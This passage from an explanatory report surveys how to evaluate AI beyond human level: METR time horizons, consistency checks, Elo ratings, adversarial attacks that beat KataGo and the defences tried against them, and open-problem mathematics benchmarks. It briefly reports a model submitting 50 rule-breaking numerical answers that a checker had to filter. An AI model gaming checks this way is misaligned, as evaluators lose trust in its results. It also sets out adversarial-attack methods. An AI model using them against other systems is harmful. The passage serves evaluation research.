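Random errors in these times weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model that passes nearly every task, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon looks too long. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for this could shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

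*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested other errors in the human times. METR counts only people who finished a task, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so it seems safer to trust the trend than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the trend.

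Multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, a chart of time horizons can show which of two models is ahead, but it's weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

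Tasks that no person has completed don't have a length that METR could put into its formula. Mathematicians have worked on some problems for more than a century without solving them, which shows only that the problems take a long time. A model can also have no horizon when people can complete all the tasks. If it passed well over half of the tasks at every length, its curve would never fall to 50%.

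Very long horizons would be hard to interpret even if the timings were perfect. METR pointed out in January 2026 that most projects that take people months involve working with others. The tasks in its main collection are all self-contained, so a model with a three-year horizon on them might be able to do what a team does in three years, or only what one person could do alone in that time.

### Objections to comparing AI with people

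The two scales depend on human baselines, many of which are poor. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others, which found that testers often used small groups of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and didn't report the uncertainty in the human scores. GPQA Diamond's human scores, for example, come from a different set of questions than its model scores. METR makes a closer comparison, since it generally gives its professionals the same instructions and tools as the models, but they are a narrow group, mostly graduates of the world's top 100 universities.

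Even with better sampling, a test may lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that AI benchmarks have it. For example, the questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model's score on arithmetic problems may change a lot when someone changes the names in them. A person who got the original problems right would presumably still get them right with new names, so the same score can be weaker evidence of mathematical ability in a model than in a person.

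The time horizon has construct validity as a measure of performance on self-contained software tasks, but it is much less clear that it measures the ability to do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two topped Epoch's overall ranking of AI capabilities. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

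Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios partly reflect the extrapolation, since METR doesn't offer precise measurements in that range. But only an enormous extrapolation error could explain all of a 33-fold difference, and METR itself found that models did worse on messier tasks.

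### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to testing whether AI can do a task instead of a person, as most benchmarks do. They argue that because developers work towards the benchmarks, such tests encourage them to build systems that replace workers, which could lower wages and increase inequality. They want evaluators to focus on how much more people can achieve with AI. They cite earlier research showing that people can work less well with a more accurate system, because they find it harder to predict when it will be wrong.

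One proposal is to start with real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone, and others would work with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. Testers would record the quality of the code, the time taken, and whether people accepted the AI's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones. They would also test people without AI before and after the experiment to see whether their own skills had improved.

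These tests are expensive and noisy, and their results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. The paper suggests simulating people with AI models for early screening, but acknowledges that the simulations probably miss much of the bias and fatigue of real users. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI on its own for basic screening and save studies with real people for systems close to release.

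METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone in the comparison had an AI, so the figure measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one, not the benefit of AI over working alone.

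The design is useful for testing beyond human performance because the program can keep getting faster and evaluators don't need to know the best possible result. But once the AI does nearly all the work, a test of the team mostly measures the AI, and the person adds little or gets in the way. Testing a person with an AI suits the risk that a criminal will use a model to plan an attack, but is a poor fit for the risk that a model will cause harm while running unsupervised.

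The best argument for keeping human comparisons is that people understand them. Romero and colleagues point out that policymakers and the public have a good sense of what people can and can't do, and that the comparison helps show which jobs AI could automate. METR's chart has been influential for this reason. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of evidence on AI risks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer describing it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

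This argument is convincing as long as the models are within the scale's range. A minister can understand what it means for a model to do two days of a programmer's work without knowing about logarithms. But for models past the limit of METR's old tasks, the most METR could reliably say was "more than 16 hours", so a government deciding whether a newer model needed stronger safeguards would need other evidence.

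## Chess and Go: superhuman play and the faults it can hide

METR's scale runs out as models improve, but chess ratings don't, because programs can play each other. Chess programs have been stronger than every human player for about two decades, and testers can still tell which is better.

### How a rating goes past the best people

Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict a result from one player's lead over the other in rating points:

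expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50, and a lead of 200, 400 or 800 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, 0.91 or 0.99. Players gain points when they score more than expected and lose points when they score less. This is the same as the ability and difficulty model, except that the opponent's ability replaces the question's difficulty.

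Strong players are hard to tell apart when they face a weak opponent, just as they would be on an easy test. Leads of 800 and 1,200 rating points give expected scores of 0.990 and 0.999. Testers can use a stronger opponent instead, either another program or the same program with more time per move. With enough games, they can measure small differences. *Useful data*, a page of measurements for the chess program Stockfish, reports that making the program look for its two best moves instead of one lowers its rating by 97 points, with an error of about 2.

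Comparing programs with people is harder. Elo predicts results only from the difference between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction for games between programs. Placing programs on the human scale requires matches against people, and there is little reason to hold those when everyone knows who will win. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) notes that there is no accepted way to convert Stockfish's search depth, the number of moves it looks ahead, into an Elo rating.

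The same problem occurs in Go, where players surround territory and capture stones on a 19 by 19 board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero that had never played a person, working up from weaker programs with known human rankings. The estimated rating was 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on the starting program and ranking. The lowest figure would put AlphaZero around 300th in the world, and the highest just below the top player's 3,845.

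The chain for KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, started from 20 games that another program had played against four leading professionals. That program won all 20, and the team assumed that it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time. Twenty straight wins are also compatible with a true win rate of 83%, which would lower the estimate of KataGo's strength by about 100 points. The difference matters little here because the team put KataGo more than 600 points above the best human even with a modest amount of search.

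All this works because chess and Go have a rule that decides who won, so nobody has to judge the moves. As Manheim points out, medicine and many other fields have no such rule. Even in chess, the result of a game doesn't show which of a program's 40 moves was a mistake.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a way to find mistakes in single decisions. If questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related too, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

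The team tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The checks used four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the rating.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should hardly change it.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move shouldn't change it.
- Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it, provided that there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

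Leela usually passed. When a position was rotated or reflected, Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180. A change of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, so these are serious errors. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after Black played it, Leela put the chance at 0%.

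Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so the failure rate depends heavily on how testers choose positions.

Some of these failures may come more from the test settings than from the programs. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of this kind on Stockfish. It found the same inconsistencies under the original settings, which included a shallow search, but far fewer with deeper searches and positions from real games, and concluded that the method is "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish". The chess results seem to be evidence that superhuman programs make rare, obvious errors when they search little, but weaker evidence that they do so at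 full strength.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts whose right answers would not be known for years. The table gives the share of cases they counted as strong violations.

| Rule | Strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | Total off by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast | Forecasts differ by more than 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
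| Some quantities, such as sporting records, can only move one way over time | Forecasts clearly out of order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Two ways of calculating the chance that both of two events happen must agree | Results differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every rule except the last. The last row looks the worst partly because the team took a square root before applying its threshold, which made that check much stricter than the first two.

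In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it relied on most reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

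### What a pass is worth

Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model's answers are right, although failing one proves that there is an error somewhere. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything will never contradict itself on opposite or reworded questions. A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of leading models on financial questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. An evaluator who looked only for inconsistency would have missed most of these errors. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often a consistent answer is wrong, since most of the right answers may have been consistent too.

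Consistency may still be useful for comparing systems. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten consistency rules and scored them by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the contradictions. They then compared these scores with the forecasters' eventual accuracy. The combined scores had correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 with accuracy, depending on the questions and the scoring method. A rule about conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, at 0.69 to 0.92. On questions made from news articles, forecasters that were more consistent on the rule about opposites were slightly less accurate.

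These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, none of them trained to pass the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, that kind became rarer, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Training a model on the checks could therefore make them useless as a measure of accuracy.

More recent models have also failed simple checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on rating chess positions written as text. The models rated 500 positions both as they were and rotated by 180 degrees, which shouldn't have affected the ratings. The most consistent model rated the two versions within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the positions.

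Many of these failures had little to do with judging chess, because the models had misread the text. They often called a rotated position illegal, in hundreds of cases claiming that one side had two kings when each side had one. Five of the six models ran without extended reasoning, and none was close to superhuman at chess. The check found a real fault, but any beginner with a board could have found it too.

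### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues looked for an opponent that could beat KataGo, instead of checking its judgements for contradictions. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random play, faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings.

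The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. These wins relied on the scoring rules used for computer Go, so a Go player might reasonably call them a technicality. The team therefore stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

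The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any person. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

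The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it easily. The Elo formula would put a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo about 620 points above it, or more than 1,200 points above the best human. The formula fails here because it gives each player a single number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

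A person can use the trick without a computer. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The player also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Three attempts to fix it

The ring attack has been hard to fix, even though it is easy to describe. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. The second was nine rounds of training in which the attacker and defender took turns to improve. The third was a new Go program built with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to test whether KataGo's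 older type of network was to blame. The table gives the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The transformer program is weaker than KataGo, so the 78% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the program as "just shy of superhuman" with half this much search.

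The defences nearly always worked against the attacks used in training, and they made new attacks require more computing power. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary that needed little computing power won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 42% at the highest setting needed about a quarter as much computing power as the defender.

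But the defenders never learned to counter the ring trick in general. Most of the successful new attacks were variants of it that people can hardly tell apart. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only meets opponents that play as it does.

### Average strength and the worst case

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far average and worst-case results can differ. A player who always chooses rock and a player who chooses at random will both break even against opponents who choose at random, so a rating based on those games would show them as equals. But anyone who knows that the first player always chooses rock can win every game by choosing paper, while nobody can gain an edge over the random player.

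Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much it loses against the opponent best suited to beating it. In small games, a computer can calculate this exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does for games with hidden information. Go has far too many positions for an exact calculation, so testers have to train an adversary and measure how well it does. The result shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

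Later work on other games has found the same gap. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested programs that play a digital card game. They were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them, though the study trained only one such opponent per program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting-game programs trained by several methods, including some meant to make them harder to exploit. A trained attacker learned to beat all of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

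A high average score therefore can't replace a worst-case test in safety evaluations. The average is a reasonable guide when a system faces ordinary users, but a malicious user will look for the inputs on which it fails. Evaluators can measure both average and worst-case performance in systems far beyond human level, since the Go researchers could count KataGo's losses without understanding its best moves.

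A worst-case result also means little without a description of the attacker. After KataGo's developer added the ring positions to its training, the original adversary's win rate fell to zero. Training the adversary further raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. An evaluator who tried only the known attack would have concluded that the problem was solved. Reports should state how much computing power the attackers had and whether they could adapt to the defence.

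### Do board games tell us about other systems?

A sceptic could say that these results are specific to Go. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, while language models learn from an enormous range of human writing and may have fewer gaps of this kind. The adversary also played about a million games against an opponent that never changed. A company that noticed a customer attacking its model repeatedly could block the account or update the model. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

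Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a system that doesn't fail badly. Go programs are much better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and learning to resist attacks shouldn't make a program worse at ordinary play. If developers can't prevent such failures in Go, they will probably find it harder to prevent them in a system that accepts any text or image.

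This argument is enough to rule out the assumption that a system becomes reliable simply by becoming superhuman. We can't infer from it how often a language model will fail or which defences will work for one. The point about blocking attackers is fair for models that a company runs on its own computers, but not for those anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as they like.

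The rule that decides who won is the hardest part of board games to carry over to other domains. A Go adversary learns from the result of each game, which shows whether its attack worked. Someone looking for the worst medical advice a model can give needs a way to recognise bad advice, and may not have one if the model's medical knowledge exceeds that of doctors. Consistency checks can catch some bad advice, such as a dose that changes when the tester rewords the question, but not advice that is wrong in the same way every time.

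## Unsolved mathematical problems as a test

People, and sometimes computers, can check a mathematical proof step by step even if they could not have found it, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. Evaluators can therefore give AI systems problems that no mathematician has solved and still find out whether the answers are right. Epoch AI gives this as an example of a benchmark that no longer relies on people being better than machines.

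A test made up of unsolved mathematical problems needs no answer key, and existing human knowledge doesn't limit what it can measure. Models can't have memorised the solutions until someone publishes them. The human baseline is zero by construction, but a problem may be open because generations of specialists have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried.

When Epoch AI piloted a set of open problems, it asked the mathematicians who contributed them how many people had seriously attempted each one, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The contributors also estimated how long the mathematician best placed to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of success. Their estimates ranged from a few weeks to ten years, though they warned that these might be no better than noise. A model that solves one of these problems has done something no person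 had done, but it may not be better than the best mathematicians given the same time, because they may never have spent a month on the problem.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 by 10 grid of digits in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Two of these squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three of these squares can all be orthogonal to each other. If a model proposed three, a short program could check them almost instantly. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between finding and checking a solution the generator-verifier gap.

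The Latin squares come from HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems (101 in an earlier version). *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of problem. Some require finding an object that may not exist, like the three squares. Others require improving on a published record. The rest require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, such as an integral that comes to about 1.77425. The program accepts a formula if its value matches the known one to 20 digits, or to as many digits as the team has verified.

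Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence, but it isn't a proof, and models can get it without any insight. A model could return the integral unsolved or have the computer calculate it numerically. Wang and colleagues prohibit such answers and use a language model to detect them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 10 valid answers and another 50 that had the right value but broke the rules, so the check lowered its score from 53% to 9%.

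The best result came from the same model at its maximum reasoning setting, which solved 13 of the 113 problems. Seven of these were among the ten problems the team included for calibration, which people had already solved. Specialists have confirmed its solutions to the other six, which were previously unsolved. None was in the top difficulty level, reserved for problems whose solutions would be major breakthroughs.

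Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems started with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians places each in one of four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only check a solution to an equation, while others use specialised mathematical software. If a problem calls for a construction that works for every whole number, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and tests it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction.

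A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If no three orthogonal squares exist, a model can never pass the problem that asks for them, however good it is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. On that estimate, the highest possible score on the 50 problems is somewhere between 30 and 45, but the exact number is unknown.

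The format also excludes most of mathematics. In the board's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Disproving it would fit the format, because a verifier could check a counterexample, but proving it would not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 while working with internal Claude models. The proof may be the year's most important result in mathematics, but a benchmark limited to checkable objects could not have included it.

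### General statements and the Lean language

Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds of problems, conjectured that any set of n whole numbers with this property must contain a number at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Examples can't settle this, because a proof has to cover every possible set and a disproof has to show that no fraction works, however small.

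Testers can write statements like this in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and ask the model to prove either the statement or its negation. A small core program then checks that each step follows from previous steps and accepted axioms. A false conjecture is therefore as good a test as a true one, except in the rare case where it can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 such conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems and had criticised using the whole catalogue as a benchmark. Many of the catalogued problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known methods. Bloom therefore chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. Each had to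 be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

Bloom admits that the choice of problems is personal. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one new idea might solve several of these. Three of the 68 conjectures are about a single question, whether the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane in a certain way is 5, 6 or 7. Proving any one of these answers would disprove the other two, so one discovery could be worth three points.

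Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet. A separate program compares the submitted theorem with the original and rejects it if the model has changed a definition or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

When Epoch AI published the first results in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 problems. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved none, nor had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The testers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup, and its total rose to five. The table covers all its attempts on those five problems.

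| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The difference between two solutions and none could easily be luck if each model had the same small chance of solving every problem. The repeated attempts make luck less likely, because GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, so its average chance of success on those was probably below 2% per attempt.

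GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 1, the conjecture about sets with different totals, during the official run, but the testers later excluded the solution because it had gone over budget. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so the testers had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol and unintentionally allowed it almost twice the planned budget. When they recalculated the costs, the solution came to $405. With a limit of $500, the score would have been 3 out of 68.

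The official run produced two solutions for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together produced five for over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September. The 17 include solutions from anyone with any budget, so they are not one model's score.

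### An 18-page proof in 1.2 million lines

A model can find a correct proof and still fail this test, because it also has to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the paper cited a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be proved from scratch.

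A failure on FrontierMath Erdős could therefore mean that the model found no way to solve the problem, or that it found a good approach but reached its spending limit while formalising it. The 3% score is best read as a lower bound on mathematical ability. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI avoided Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems, where a model can use any reasoning to reach the answer.

The First Proof project uses ordinary written proofs instead. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, and experts grade the models' answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 problems correctly in the October 2026 round, for a total of $36. Lean may explain some of the gap between 70% and 3%, but much of it probably comes from the problems, which all had known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof needed 30 expert reviewers for two days, and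 it has to find new reviewers and problems for every round.

Lean can't guarantee that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formalised Erdős statements and resolved nine. One statement referred to the "density" of a set, and the system disproved it under one reading and proved it under another. It remains open under a third. Someone who understands the problem still has to check that the formal statement matches it, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

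### Repairs to the list

Epoch AI's public log of changes to FrontierMath: Open Problems shows how much maintenance such a test needs. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers were too likely to miss correct solutions. One of them, about recognising a certain type of knot, had been the pilot's example of a "breakthrough" problem. Epoch AI later removed another problem because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for the verifier to check.

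Testers can try a verifier on similar problems with known answers, as Epoch AI does. But they don't know what a solution to the open problem will look like, so the verifier may reject an approach they hadn't thought of.

Other problems turned out to be less important than they had seemed. Epoch AI removed one in March because a solution wouldn't be publishable in its own right, and another in July because it wasn't notable enough. The first already had an AI-generated solution. Removing solved problems for being minor can raise the suspicion that evaluators think less of any problem a machine can solve. But mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was, and sometimes only the solution reveals the mistake. Epoch AI tried to limit that suspicion by publishing in advance the reasons it might discount a success, such as a forgotten paper that already contained most of the solution,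 or a huge computer search that needed little mathematical insight.

Credit has been harder to settle. On 11 August, Epoch AI marked a problem about the symmetries of polynomials as solved by humans. The team that solved it had used AI, and one member said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, which asked for a 668 by 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had credited that solution to three people and Claude.

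At the time, AI got credit only if it had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and applied it to several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when a yes-or-no answer is needed. The number of problems "solved by AI" can therefore rise without any new solutions. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this in its official runs because the model works alone.

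Finally, a problem becomes a less reliable test once someone publishes a proof, because later models may learn the proof in training. FrontierMath: Open Problems retires solved problems and so gives no percentage scores. It can show that AI has reached a certain tier, but it can't rank models by how many problems they solve.

Epoch AI is keeping solved problems in FrontierMath Erdős for now, because none of the models it had evaluated by late October were trained on data recent enough to include the solutions. For later models, it plans to compare all models on the problems that were still open at the training cutoff. This is fair, but the remaining problems will be the ones earlier systems and mathematicians couldn't solve, so a 3% score in 2027 may represent much more ability than a 3% score in September 2026.

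The supply of problems can also shrink before a test is ready. Two problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), another benchmark of open problems, were solved while the paper was being prepared. Larger collections last longer, and *OEIS Open* (2026) has 492 conjectures about number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom object that the mathematical significance of these conjectures is uncertain.

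### Why the number of attempts matters

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. This is about $200 per result, but it covers only the problems the model solved. In Epoch AI's official run, GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $465 together, while nearly all of the $20,000 total was spent on failures.

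OpenAI hadn't published the number of problems it had tried, so outsiders had to guess. A commenter on Understanding AI put the success rate at 1% to 5% at most. A company that announces ten solutions has a success rate of 50% if it tried 20 problems, but 0.5% if it tried 2,000. Someone deciding whether to use the model on a new problem needs to know that rate. Adamczewski and Bloom list other things that such announcements often leave out, including how much help people gave and how other models do on the same problems.

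OpenAI disclosed more with its next release, on 6 October. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release and found that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired another 14. One paper proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had considered far out of reach.

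The 372 problems are about 9% of those attempted, and the full solutions are about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The table compares several success rates from 2026.

| Problems | Who tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt, $300 each | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| HorizonMath, unsolved problems only | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum setting | 6 of 103 | 6% |
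| OpenAI's October release | Internal OpenAI model | 372 of about 4,000, some only in part | 9% |
| First Proof, October round | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The 100 most-discussed open problems | Anyone, over six months | 32 of 100 | 32% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because they come from different problems and budgets. They show how much a success rate depends on who chose the problems, and a company that chooses its own can get almost any rate it wants. Using a list that someone else fixed in advance avoids this. Bloom's 68 problems are therefore useful even for work done outside Epoch AI, since OpenAI didn't pick them to suit its October release.

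The last row of the table comes from djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. The 32 solved in the six months to early December 2026 are more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. This is the best evidence here that AI has changed mathematics as a whole. It is weak evidence about any one model, because nobody knows how many teams worked on the 100 problems or what they spent. Anyone ranking problems afterwards also has to leave out papers written because of a solution, since these would push solved problems up the list.

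The releases also help answer the worry that AI is good only at problems a verifier can check. Romik had predicted that AI's breakthroughs would, for at least a year, be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. Counterexamples settled only 21% of the problems in OpenAI's October release, and the paper on the weaker Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. AI may still find counterexamples easier, since their share of its results also depends on how many problems of each kind it attempted, but it is clearly capable of long general proofs.

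For some questions, the number of failures hardly matters. One verified proof is enough to show that a system can solve a problem of that kind. A government worried that a model could break an encryption scheme would care about a single success, even if it came after 10,000 failures.

### Does the test harm mathematics?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' efforts to solve major mathematical problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve such problems, but think these efforts are bad for mathematics. Tao (2026) published their joint declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

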